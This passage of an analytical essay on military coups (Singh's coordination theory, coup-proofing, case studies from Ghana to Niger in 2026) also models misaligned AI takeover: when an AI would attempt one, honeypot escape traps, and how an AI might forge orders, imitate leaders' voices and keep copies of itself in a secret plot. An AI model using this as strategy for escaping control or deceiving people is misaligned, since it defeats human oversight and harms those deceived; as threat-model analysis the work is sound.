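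Trade of this kind makes waiting valuable. With G and L both equal to 1, peaceful trade worth 0.6 to the system would raise its threshold from 50% to 80%. But the effect shrinks as the value of a successful takeover grows. If a takeover were worth 9, the same trade would raise the threshold only from 10% to 16%. Salib and Goldstein argue that people will have something to offer for longer than many expect, even if AI systems become better at every task, because AI labour may be too valuable to use for some kinds of work. They do not claim that these rights would rule out conflict.

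A higher threshold helps if opportunities come and go, because it leads the system to pass up some of them without creating new ones. But if the system's position improves while it waits, a postponed attempt may be more dangerous than the one it replaces. Property and income could improve that position, since the system could spend its earnings on computing power. The case for these rights is therefore strongest if people use the extra time to make AI systems safer or to improve their own defences.

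### Whether an AI would judge its chances well

All of this assumes that plotters know their odds. If they don't, the success rate doesn't measure their threshold for acting. Suppose many groups of officers each have a 30% chance of success, but their estimates range from 10% to 50%, and none will act on less than 50%. Only the most overconfident groups will act, and about 30% of them will succeed. A success rate of one half could therefore come from plotters who demanded much better odds and thought they had them.

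Misaligned AI systems could make the same mistake, and there seems to be no direct evidence on how well they would estimate their chances. Carlsmith's scenarios include models with false beliefs about whether scheming is a good strategy. A very capable system might know more about computer security than any coup plotter, and it might be able to rehearse its plans in simulation and compare estimates across many instances. However, copies of one model would probably share blind spots, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the estimate was right. The system would also have few past AI takeover attempts to learn from, and it might not know about defences its developers had kept secret.

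Carlsmith suggests that developers can make a system's chance of success harder to estimate by making real opportunities to escape difficult to distinguish from traps. If a real opportunity offers an 80% chance of success but half of all apparent opportunities are traps, the system's overall chance is only 40%. That would deter a system that acts only when its chance is at least one half. A system that expected to be replaced and would accept a 10% chance would still try, and developers would catch it in a trap half the time. The system that held back would be harder to find because it would have done nothing to reveal itself.

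## How a coup wins or loses the support of the undecided

A few hundred soldiers can start a coup, but they usually cannot hold a country if the rest of the army fights them. Their chances depend largely on officers who first hear of the coup after it has begun and have only hours to choose a side. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most of these officers want to be on the winning side, whichever it is, so a coup tends to succeed when its leaders make success look certain. If he is right, the odds depend partly on what officers come to believe about one another during the coup, so plotters cannot work them out in advance from the number of troops and tanks alone.

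### Battles, elections and coordination games

Some scholars analyse a coup as a small battle. Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill, and assumes that the more competent side will probably win. Singh objects that both sides want to govern the country afterwards, so neither wants a civil war, and the side that falls behind usually surrenders or flees (Orbach, 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). Officers also told Singh that they would not sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause (The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*).

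Other scholars treat a coup as an election in which only armed people vote. A historian once told Orbach that the 1944 plot against Hitler was Nazi Germany's last election, in which the generals voted and almost all chose Hitler. Singh rejects this view too. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said that their political beliefs had little influence on which side they took. They chose the side they thought would win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their men.

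Singh's alternative is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. He uses the standard example of two people who prefer different outings but would each rather go together than alone. Similarly, an officer may prefer the president to the plotters but care more about being on the same side as the rest of the army.

Plotters often seize the radio station, partly because a broadcast lets each officer know what the others have heard. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. If a plotter telephones ten colonels separately to say that the army has joined him, each knows only what he himself was told, whereas if the plotter broadcasts the claim, each can assume that the other nine have heard it too.

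Singh thinks the plotters should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that the important commanders support them, rather than to explain why their cause is just. The claim may be false when they make it but become true because officers act on it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power* (Sutton, 2016), a review of the book.

### Rank and success

Singh compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He studied in detail seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and the Soviet attempt of August 1991. Like Powell and Thyne, he excludes conspiracies, according to the definition quoted in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016).

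Singh sorted 471 coup attempts by the position of their leaders. Coups from the top usually involve generals. Coups from the middle involve majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, and coups from the bottom involve anyone from enlisted men up to captains. Coups from the middle and bottom make up 197 of the attempts. Singh found that coups with higher-ranking leaders were more likely to succeed. He argues that generals can use their connections and control over information to make a coup look settled, while attempts by lower ranks are more likely to end in bloodshed.

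Albrecht and colleagues found a large gap of the same kind in their data, though they divided officers by whether they belonged to the political elite, regardless of rank. Attempts by elite officers succeeded 76.4% of the time, and attempts by other officers 29% of the time. The overall success rate of about one in two is therefore a poor estimate for either group.

This gap has at least two other explanations. Sutton points out that senior officers may command more force. They may also be choosier about when to act. A general who already lives well might gain 1 from a successful coup and lose 3 from a failed one, so by the threshold in the previous section he would act only if the chance of success was at least 75%. A lieutenant who stood to gain 7 and lose 3 would act at 30%. I chose these numbers to match the data, but the example shows that the gap could arise even if rank didn't help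 plotters persuade anyone.

Singh's other main statistical finding is that coups are more likely to succeed where earlier coups have succeeded. He argues that past successes make officers expect the next coup to succeed. But a country whose presidential guard was weak during one coup may still have a weak guard during the next, which would produce the same pattern whatever officers expected. In a review for The Strategy Bridge, Beth Rabinowitz adds that officers could blame earlier failures on incompetent leaders and judge a respected new leader afresh. The statistics therefore fit Singh's theory but give little reason to prefer it to other explanations.

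### One officer's decision

Suppose an officer hears that a coup has begun and has to decide whether to join. His payoffs are as follows.

| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | gains b | loses c |
| He stays out | loses d | 0 |

Here b might be a promotion, c a prison sentence and d dismissal by the new rulers. If he believes that the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c, while staying out is worth −p × d. He should join when

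p × b − (1 − p) × c ≥ −p × d, which rearranges to p ≥ c / (b + c + d).

Suppose the promotion is worth 2, prison −6 and dismissal −4. The threshold is then 6 / 12, or 50%. If he puts the chance of success at 40%, joining is worth −2.8 and staying out −1.6, so he stays out. At 60%, joining is worth −1.2 and staying out −2.4, so he joins.

With these payoffs, if the coup has a 60% chance of success, the officer expects to end up worse off than if there had been no coup, but he joins because staying out would be even worse. The same holds for any chance between 50% and 75%, and he is glad of the coup only above 75%. An entire officer corps could join for the same reason, so the plotters' popularity may be a poor guide to how many people will join them.

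Unlike the plotters before the coup, the officer cannot keep things as they were by doing nothing. The more harshly he expects the new rulers to punish him for staying out, the less confident he needs to be that the coup will succeed before he joins. If they would imprison him for years rather than dismiss him, d rises from 4 to 12 and his threshold falls to 30%. If he expects them to leave bystanders alone, his threshold rises to 75%.

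Suppose each undecided officer will join a coup if they think it has at least a 50% chance of success, and will otherwise stay out. If the officers all expect one another to join, they will think the coup likely to succeed and join it. If they all expect one another to stay out, they will stay out, and the coup will probably fail. Either expectation would prove correct, even if the army's weapons and the officers' opinion of the president were the same in both cases.

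### Why near-identical attempts can end differently

Officers differ in how many others must join a coup before they will. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used the example of a crowd that might riot to show how much such small differences between people can matter. Each person in the crowd has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before he or she will join.

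In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts rioting alone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two rioters, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

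Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same. The first person would still start alone, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody would follow. One person would riot instead of 100, although the average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Someone who saw the two outcomes would probably conclude that one crowd was furious and the other nearly content.

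Two nearly identical coups could end differently. If one more commander is awake, or one fewer is in the capital, the first few defections may not happen, and then the rest won't either. Even someone who had interviewed every officer the week before might not be able to predict which coup would succeed.

The example also shows that a bluff can work even if people believe it only briefly. In the second crowd, a false report that two people were rioting would bring in both people with a threshold of 2. There would then be three actual rioters, enough to bring in the person with a threshold of 3, and eventually all 100 would join.

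Granovetter chose evenly spaced thresholds to show that one person's choice can decide whether a riot spreads, but real thresholds are probably less evenly spread. If ten people were willing to start the riot, one person's hesitation would make no difference. If nobody had a threshold between 5 and 40, falsely claiming that two or three more people had joined would achieve very little. So we should expect some coups to be decided by small accidents, but many others to succeed or fail by a wide margin.

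### Accra, April 1967

In February 1966, Ghana's army and police overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah and set up the National Liberation Council to govern. On 17 April 1967, Lieutenant Samuel Arthur tried to overthrow the council. He took about 120 soldiers from a reconnaissance unit at Ho to the capital, Accra, before dawn. They attacked the army's headquarters, the seat of government and the broadcasting station, and killed General Emmanuel Kotoka, who had helped lead the 1966 coup.

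Arthur's men took the radio station and announced that they had seized power. Senior officers could have crushed his very small force, but they could not tell how many units were behind the announcement. Singh argues that this uncertainty, which he calls the "fog of coup", discouraged them from resisting at first. Then mid-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted the plotters and arrested them. The government later executed Arthur and another lieutenant, Moses Yeboah, by firing squad.

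Singh sees the attempt's near success as support for his theory. Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge, finds this odd because loyal officers stopped the plotters even though the plotters controlled the message. The case seems to her to show that loyalty mattered more than coordination.

I think the case supports both, but for different parts of the day. The broadcast seems to have kept senior officers from acting, which is hard to explain by firepower. But it did not win Arthur enough active support, which he needed once somebody called his bluff. Singh's theory is better at explaining how such a small coup got so far than why it failed. To explain the failure, we would need to know why those officers confronted the plotters when their superiors did not. They may have been more loyal, or they may have learned how few men Arthur had.

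### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet plotters were far stronger, as they included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers, and the head of the KGB, the state security service. Rabinowitz describes the attempt as a hard case for any theory of coups because it failed despite the support of the high command.

On 18 August a delegation visited President Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and demanded that he declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused, and they held him there with his telephones cut off. Early the next morning, state radio and television announced that Gorbachev was ill and that Vice-President Gennady Yanayev was replacing him. An emergency committee took charge, and tanks entered Moscow.

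The plotters had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, then the largest of the Soviet republics. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside it and called on people to resist. At the plotters' televised press conference that evening, viewers could see Yanayev's hands shaking. The same evening Major Sergei Yevdokimov, who commanded a tank battalion, sided with the parliament's defenders, and some of his tanks stayed to protect the building.

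A few tanks could not have stopped the Soviet army, but they were visible evidence that its officers were beginning to change sides. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's supporters said that soldiers were leaving the plotters in great numbers, and much of what they spread was misinformation. The plotters themselves became almost certain that their troops would not obey.

The plotters prepared to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, refused to take part. Three civilians died during a confrontation with armoured vehicles near the building, but the assault never took place. On 21 August the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed. Gorbachev returned to the capital early on 22 August.

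Singh's theory fits the plotters' loss of nerve especially well, since they gave up while they still had far more soldiers than Yeltsin. It less clearly explains Alpha's refusal. Alpha's officers may have thought the plotters would lose, but an assault would also have meant killing many unarmed people, which they may have been unwilling to do even for a winner. The crowd outside the parliament therefore probably mattered too, though this one case cannot show how much civilians can do to stop a usurper.

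### Separating expectations from outcomes

Singh's main difficulty is measuring what officers expected without relying on what happened next. An officer who joined a winning coup will probably remember expecting it to win. He also has a reason to say that he was protecting his men, especially if the alternative is to admit that he supported a dictator. The three hundred hours of interviews are valuable, but the interviewees already knew how the coups had ended.

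A plotter's message is also hard to judge without knowing whether the coup succeeded. During the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, soldiers seized and broadcast from a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone. Orbach says that the rebels did just what Singh would have recommended. But *Why Turkey's coup failed, according to an expert* (2016) reports Singh's view at the time that they had failed to make success look likely, and notes that no coup leader appeared on television. Singh similarly attributes the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela to a garbled message.

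Either judgement may be correct, but if a failed coup is always judged afterwards to have had a poor message, no coup could count against the theory. In one fair test, researchers would rate transcripts of coup broadcasts without knowing the country or the outcome. If their ratings predicted success among plotters of equal rank and strength, that would be much better evidence than the correlations with rank and past outcomes.

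Orbach also criticises the choice of cases. Seven of the eight come from Ghana, and the dataset begins in 1950, which excludes the interwar coups of Europe and East Asia. He thinks this led Singh to conclude too quickly that ideology does not matter. In February 1936, Japanese lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several political and military leaders. Some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if his generals did not act. Few soldiers would defy an emperor they considered divine, so the army turned against the rebels, and the rebels' own men began to desert.

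On the afternoon of 20 July 1944, many German officers believed the plotters' assurances that the whole army had joined the coup against Hitler. After Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even people who had supported the plot began to desert it. Both sides had assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow the generals against Hitler while he lived.

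Orbach is right that ideology mattered in both cases, but it could have done so by shaping what officers expected others to do. A Japanese officer who privately thought the emperor an ordinary man still had good reason to expect everyone else to obey him. Singh's claim needs to be narrower. An officer's own beliefs may matter much less to his choice than his guess about other people's beliefs, and a plotter cannot change that guess with just any broadcast.

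Anderson thinks countries where bloodless coups are almost routine need a different analysis from countries where a coup is a complete break with the past, as in Chile in 1973. By his count, Ghana had ten coups or attempted coups between 1967 and 1981, so its officers had a lot of practice in judging which side would win.

### If the plotters were AI systems

If Singh is right that the undecided usually settle the outcome of a coup, replacing human conspirators with copies of one AI model would solve only part of the plotters' problem. Employees, soldiers and officials outside the plot would still have to decide whether to help, resist or stand aside, and other AI systems might have to as well. How readily copies of one model would agree with one another is a separate question.

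An AI system could find it difficult to recruit people openly. In the joining condition, b + d is the difference between how the winners treat people who helped them and people who did not. If people expected AI systems to treat all humans alike after a takeover, b + d would be zero and the threshold would be 100%. Nobody would risk prison to join unless they were certain the takeover would succeed. An AI system would have to convince people that it would treat its helpers better than other people, or pay them in advance.

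An AI attempting a coup might do better by hiding from people that they were choosing a side. An employee who received forged instructions from a manager might carry them out as ordinary work. If the AI could imitate voices and write convincing orders, it could also tell many officials at once that their colleagues had already complied. That would give it some of the influence that Singh attributes to generals, without their rank or years of connections.

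Defenders would need a way to tell people that the orders were false. Erdoğan did this by telephone, and the Soviet plotters never silenced Yeltsin. Both men were also easy to recognise. If an AI system could imitate such leaders convincingly, an official who received two contradictory calls might reasonably wait until one was confirmed, and that delay could help whichever side was already in control.

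## Secrecy, speed and lost momentum

Plotters can't safely ask undecided officers for support in advance, because any of them might report the plot. Each recruit may bring troops or access to a building but could also talk, so plotters have to decide how many people to recruit.

Suppose each of n people independently leaks the plot with probability q. The chance that nobody leaks it is

(1 − q)^n.

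If each person has a 2% chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret 82% of the time with 10 people, about half the time with 34, and only 13% of the time with 100. Delay raises the risk of exposure just as recruitment does. If the 2% risk applies to each month, ten people who wait ten months run the same risk as 100 people who wait one.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example of the trade-off, that a plot that stays secret succeeds with probability n / (n + 20), so that 20 people give it an even chance and 100 people give it 83%. Multiplied by the chance of secrecy, the overall chance is 27% for 10 people and 11% for 100. The best size is 23 people, which gives only 34%. If q were 0.1% instead, the best size would be about 130 people and the overall chance 76%, so plotters who rarely leak can succeed with a much larger conspiracy.

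### What the independence assumption hides

People in the same plot often resemble one another. Suppose that in half of all plots nobody would ever talk, and in the other half each person has a 4% chance of talking. The average chance of talking is still 2%, but a plot of 100 people now stays secret 51% of the time instead of 13%. Copies of one AI model might be an extreme case, since probably either all of them or none would tend to report the plot.

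Other complications make large plots riskier than the formula predicts. Plotters usually approach their closest friends first, so the hundredth recruit is probably less reliable than the tenth. The number n should also include people who refuse to join, because they know about the plot too. One arrest can lead to others if the police make the prisoner talk, although plotters can limit this by telling each member only what they need to know.

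Plotters can also use soldiers who don't know about the plot. The German plotters of 1944 did this with Operation Valkyrie, an official plan for putting down unrest inside Germany. Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion in Berlin, followed his orders and surrounded the government quarter. But he had never agreed to join a coup, and he changed sides that evening after Hitler spoke to him by telephone. Employees who helped an AI system because of forged instructions might likewise stop once they learned the instructions were fake.

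### Luttwak's case for speed

In his handbook, Luttwak describes a coup as the takeover of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. The forces that could defeat the plotters are usually much larger than their own, but those forces have to learn that something is happening and work out what it is. Then someone with authority has to give an order, other commanders have to accept it, and the troops have to move.

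Until then the plotters have a first-mover advantage, because they can act before the other side is ready. Luttwak therefore wants them to use all their forces at once. In his plan, small teams seize the most dangerous members of the government just before the coup begins openly, while others take the guarded buildings and the means of communication. The plotters initially need most of the army only to stay in barracks, and it may do so if loyal commanders cannot reach one another.

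Singh's theory gives plotters a different reason to hurry. An hour without resistance makes a coup look as if it has already won, even if loyal forces could still organise. Luttwak is more concerned with what those forces can physically do. Both effects could operate in the same coup, so it is hard to tell from a case history which mattered more.

### Three failures before Niger

The table compares the timing of four failed attempts. All times are local, and most are approximate.

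| Attempt | First open move | Ruler next heard or seen | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 20 July 1944 | 12.42 p.m., when the bomb explodes | 6.30 p.m., when the radio reports that Hitler is alive; he speaks on air at 1 a.m. | Soon after midnight, when a general has the Berlin leaders shot |
| Turkey, 15–16 July 2016 | 10 p.m. | 12.25 a.m. | The next morning, when soldiers on the Bosphorus bridge surrender |
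| Wagner, 23–24 June 2023 | Evening of 23 June | 10 a.m. on 24 June | 8.30 p.m. on 24 June, when the column turns back |
| Niger, 29 August 2026 | Between midnight and 1 a.m. | 4 September | Early evening of 29 August |

The German plotters lost about three hours at the start because their colleagues in Berlin heard conflicting reports about whether Hitler was dead. Most of the Valkyrie orders went out only at about 4 p.m. The plotters controlled the home army's headquarters, and their troops reached the main broadcasting building, but they didn't take it off the air or completely cut off Hitler's headquarters. The undecided turned against them after that evening's radio announcement. In Paris, the plotters arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and the security police, then released them the same night because the coup in Berlin had collapsed.

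In Turkey, the plotters had planned to start at 3 a.m. According to the official account, an officer warned the intelligence service the afternoon before, so the plotters brought the coup forward to the evening, when millions of people were still awake. They captured the country's most senior general, the state broadcaster and the Bosphorus bridges, but they missed President Erdoğan, who had left his holiday hotel before commandos arrived. They also left private television channels and mobile networks running. The general in charge of the army in Istanbul came out against the coup during the night, and large crowds confronted the soldiers.

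The Wagner march fits the definition of a coup attempt only loosely. Wagner was a private military company that fought for Russia in Ukraine. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, said he wanted to remove the heads of the armed forces, not President Putin. He was short of time because the defence ministry had ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his control over them. His men took the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don with almost no resistance and sent a column towards Moscow, but they did not capture the defence minister or the chief of the general staff.

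Most of the Russian army took neither side. Few units fought the column, though it shot down several aircraft, and no senior commander publicly joined it. Putin called the march treason on television, and that evening Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later. Luttwak's plotters hope the army will stay out of the way, but that was not enough for Prigozhin, who had no control over the government in Moscow.

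### Niamey, 29 August 2026

Accounts of the attempt in Niger agree on its main targets but not on their order. Asadu (2026), in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*, reports that the shooting began around midnight at the capital's airport, which contains Airbase 101. Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) places the first fighting at the presidential palace and the state broadcaster, and says the attackers retreated to the airbase after the Presidential Guard repelled them. If Janes is right, the rebels spent most of the day defending the airbase after their attack on the centre of government had failed.

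The rebels never took the palace. Soldiers tried to enter, but the guard pushed them back, a security source told the news agency AFP (Ehigiator, 2026, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*). State television went off the air for just over an hour and returned at about 10 a.m. But the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* notes that the rebels never fully controlled the broadcaster and issued no official statement. Officers elsewhere could see that something was wrong, but nobody had told them who was leading the revolt or why it was likely to succeed.

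The fight for the airbase was much closer. The rebels took other soldiers hostage there and held out for hours. Wassim Nasr, a researcher at the Soufan Center, told Asadu that the rebels outnumbered the guards sent to retake the base, and that it was unclear who was in control until Russian forces intervened. Russia's Africa Corps, a paramilitary force under the defence ministry, has only about 200 to 300 people in Niger, but its headquarters is at the same airport. It supported the guard on the ground and from the air. The Egmont Institute reports that exploding drones hit the remaining rebels hard and hastened their surrender. Loyal forces had retaken the base by early evening, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes*.

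The Russian ambassador said Niger had asked for help and that the intervention had been especially important. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but independent analysts and a diplomatic source gave similar accounts. The help came from the kind of outside power that Luttwak thinks can ruin a coup. He lists a country's independence from such powers as a condition for success, because otherwise plotters can seize the capital and still face a force they don't control.

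The Presidential Guard sided with Tchiani, three security sources told Reuters (*Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny*, 2026). There was no clear moment when the rest of the army turned. Reinforcements from outside the capital were stopped on the way or left too late to help the rebels, according to the Egmont Institute.

Tchiani was reportedly inside the palace during the attack, according to Legit.ng's *Recent Nigerien Coup Attempt*. Africanews' *Thousands rally to back Niger authorities after thwarted mutiny* (2026) reports that he had made no statement or public appearance by 2 September, when thousands of people rallied in his support. Two days later he chaired a cabinet meeting, according to Le Sahel's *Communiqué du Conseil des Ministres du vendredi 04 septembre 2026* (2026). allAfrica's *Une semaine après la mutinerie* (2026) reports that he still had not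 spoken publicly about the attack by 5 September. His government survived without the kind of prompt public statement that Erdoğan had made.

Several of the junta's claims are much less certain than these facts. State media said "hundreds of disaffected soldiers" took part, but Reuters had not independently confirmed this. The defence minister first described the events as an outburst of discontent and avoided the word "coup". By 4 September, the cabinet was calling them an operation led by the French government. France has consistently denied earlier accusations of this kind. The analysts and diplomats who spoke to the Associated Press for *Niger's junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* pointed instead to worsening militant violence and poor conditions in the army.

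It is also unclear whether the rebels meant to take power. The Egmont Institute observes that the palace, the airport and the broadcaster are the usual targets of a coup in the region, but that the rebels may have changed their aims during the night. Journal du Mali's *la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* concluded on 1 September that the public evidence established an armed mutiny but not yet an organised plan to seize power. If the mutiny began as a protest over conditions, the rebels may have failed to announce a new government because they never planned one. That would make Niger a poor test of how quickly a coup has to finish.

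### A fast success in Gabon

Gabon's coup of 30 August 2023 took less than a day. Before dawn, the election authority announced that President Ali Bongo had won a third term. Officers soon appeared on television to annul the result and dissolve the country's institutions. They confined Bongo to his residence, and by evening they had named General Brice Oligui Nguema the new leader.

Oligui commanded the Republican Guard, which protected the president, so his men did not have to find Bongo or fight their way to him. Bongo released a video that day asking his friends around the world to "make noise", but no significant force came to his rescue.

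### Whether delay causes failure

A coup may drag on because the plotters are too weak to win quickly, in which case a faster start might not have changed the result. Similarly, patients who spend longer in hospital may be more likely to die, but mostly because they were sicker when they arrived, and sending them home early would not save them.

In the German case, the effects of delay are hard to separate from those of Hitler's survival. The delay in Berlin gave Hitler's supporters time to respond, but the plotters hesitated largely because they had reason to think he was alive. If they had issued their orders at 1 p.m., more commanders might have obeyed before learning that he had survived. But Hitler could still have telephoned Remer later in the afternoon, and Remer would probably have changed sides anyway.

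Niger's coup of July 2023 shows that time can help plotters. Tchiani's Presidential Guard detained President Bazoum on the morning of 26 July, but the army command did not endorse the coup until the next day. The Egmont Institute says time worked in the plotters' favour because they won over leading figures in the security forces during those 24 hours. Bazoum posted a defiant message online on the second morning, but it did not save him. An extra day seems to help whichever side is gaining support, and the plotters had the advantage of holding the president.

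Accidental delays would provide better evidence. If fog held up an aircraft carrying some of the plotters, or a lorry broke down, the delay would have little to do with how strong they were. Researchers could compare these coups with others that had similar leaders and forces but started on time. If the delayed ones failed more often, that would suggest delay itself reduces a coup's chances. The early start in Turkey is not a clean test, because the leak that changed the timing also warned the government.

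Hourly records of when each unit chose a side would help too. If most units were neutral at dawn and backed the government only after loyal reinforcements arrived at noon, a faster coup might have won. But if most had privately decided to resist before the coup stalled, speed would have made less difference, though a quick victory might still have stopped them from acting. Researchers would also need to include attempts that collapsed within an hour, because leaving out fast failures would make speed look more useful than it is.

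In these cases, the plotters' weakness probably explains failure better than delay does. In all four failures the plotters missed the ruler or the officials they most wanted to remove, while the successful coups in Gabon and in Niger in 2023 came from the force guarding the president. But delay may have mattered in Niger in 2026, because it gave the Russians time to intervene while some of the rebels' reinforcements were still on the road. The cases are too few and too different to measure the effect of either weakness or delay.

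An AI system that could act much faster than people would gain most from its speed if time were its only constraint. If it had seized some servers but not their electricity supply, moving faster might not help, because people could still switch the servers off.

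## How governments guard against coups, and what a failed attempt changes

In 2023, soldiers in Gabon and Niger removed the presidents who relied on them for protection. Any ruler faces some version of this problem, because a force strong enough to defend him could also overthrow him. The measures rulers take against this are called coup-proofing. The evidence suggests that these measures can make coups much more likely to fail, but are less effective at preventing attempts.

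### The main methods

*Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012) divides methods of preventing coups into those that make soldiers less willing to attempt one and those that make them less able to carry one out. Good salaries and modern equipment reduce willingness, because an officer who already has them has less to gain from a new government. President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia also provided his soldiers with subsidised beer.

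Loyal appointments also make commanders less willing to join a coup. A ruler chooses relatives, members of his own ethnic group or outsiders with no following, who would probably lose their posts if he fell. Surveillance makes a plot harder to keep secret, since the plotters may approach an informer. Rotation moves commanders to new posts before their troops become personally loyal to them, though new commanders also know their units less well.

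The most visible method is counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up armed forces outside the army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, militia or militarised police force. Plotters must then win over or defeat several forces whose commanders seldom meet.

Mobutu Sese Seko used most of these methods in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. After seizing power in 1965 he tried to build a professional army, but in 1966 its high command pushed him into dismissing his prime minister, and he came to fear the army. Military spending per soldier rose from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975, but more and more of the money went to graft instead of training, and ethnicity became a main basis for promotion. By 1980 Zaire had one of the world's most elaborate sets of rival forces, including a special presidential division, a civil guard and several intelligence services. Mobutu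 ruled for more than 30 years, and no coup removed him.

### What rival forces achieve

Powell tested these methods using data on 151 countries from 1962 to 2008. His model first estimates the chance of a coup attempt in a given year, then the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Higher military spending per soldier seems to prevent coup attempts. The yearly chance of an attempt falls from 3.3% in a country with low spending (the 20th percentile) to 1.9% in one with high spending (the 80th). National wealth appeared to matter when Powell left this spending out of the analysis, but it had no clear effect once he accounted for it. Rich countries may be safer partly because they can afford to keep their soldiers content.

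Rival forces had no clear effect on whether coups were attempted, but they made attempts much less likely to succeed. The same move from the 20th to the 80th percentile on a measure of counterbalancing cuts an attempt's chance of success from 69% to 36%. When the measure is a count of separate forces able to fight on the ground, the chance falls from 77% to 22%. Powell's journal article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covers 1961 to 2000 and reports that both spending and counterbalancing deter "coup activity", so the finding that rival forces have no clear effect on attempts may depend on the years and measures he used.

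De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, also found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. She combined new data on security forces across countries and over time with studies of 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed. Her main contribution was to examine whether rival forces stop coups because plotters find it hard to coordinate with them or because those forces have their own reasons to resist. She found much more evidence of resistance.

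Singh's account of how an officer decides, discussed earlier, helps explain this. A member of the presidential guard may expect the new rulers to disband his unit whatever he does, so unlike an ordinary officer, he gains nothing by joining the winning side. The plotters could promise to keep the guard, but its members would have little reason to believe them. This reasoning does not apply when the guard's own commander leads the coup.

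These results fit poorly with Capozza's theory that plotters wait for good enough odds. The theory implies that strong rival forces should reduce the number of attempts but not their success rate, and Powell and De Bruin found something closer to the reverse. The theory's one good defence is that rulers probably build rival forces where they most fear a coup. Those countries might have seen even more attempts without the new forces, which a simple comparison would miss. But the lower success rate still suggests that many plotters do not fully adjust to the worse odds.

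### When a new force provokes a coup

Creating a rival force can anger the army. De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, compares four governments that created one, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Kwame Nkrumah set up a presidential guard in Ghana and Modibo Keita a popular militia in Mali, and the army overthrew both men. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police forces and stayed in power.

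Across De Bruin's full data, coup attempts were more likely in the year after a ruler created a rival force. She acknowledges that she cannot tell whether the new force provoked the attempt or the ruler created it because he saw one coming. When she separated the forces by type, the risk was higher after the creation of militias and intelligence services, but not of presidential guards or militarised police. So Ghana's guard may have been an unlucky case, or Nkrumah's other problems may have mattered more.

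Which measures work may also depend on who is plotting. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue, from a study of coups in the Middle East and North Africa, that elite officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different incentives, opportunities and capacities. The same measure is therefore unlikely to work against both a general with a cabinet seat and a captain in a distant garrison.

### The cost in weaker armies and civil war

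Measures that keep an army from organising a coup may also keep it from organising a military campaign. *Regime vulnerability and the diversionary threat of force* (Powell, 2014) gives two reasons to expect this: rival forces take resources from the regular army, and they make it harder for units to act together. Purges add to the problem because they put loyalty ahead of competence, and dismissed soldiers can take their training to an insurgency.

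Some governments have openly accepted a weaker military to reduce the risk of a coup. Within six months of the end of its War of Independence, the United States cut its army to 700 men. Congress soon reduced it to 80 privates and a few officers to guard military stores, although the country had just fought a major power.

For weaker states, the result may be civil war. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) finds that efforts to prevent coups generally raise this risk. Powell's dissertation found that the danger was greatest for authoritarian rulers who had strong rival forces and faced a high risk of a coup. The reason, according to *Leader survival strategies* (Powell 2017), is that a ruler who fears a coup keeps his best troops in the capital, while one who feels safe can send them against rebels in the provinces. In 1997, rebels with help from neighbouring states crossed Zaire and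 drove out Mobutu, despite his many security forces.

De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to when a rival force is present. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the attempt of 1965, which became a civil war. Resistance from a rival force can therefore make a coup fail, but it can also make the attempt much bloodier.

### What a ruler learns when a coup fails

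Before a coup, a ruler has trouble telling loyal officers from disloyal ones, since both praise him. An attempt forces them to join, resist or stay out, and even those who stay out have turned down a chance to remove him.

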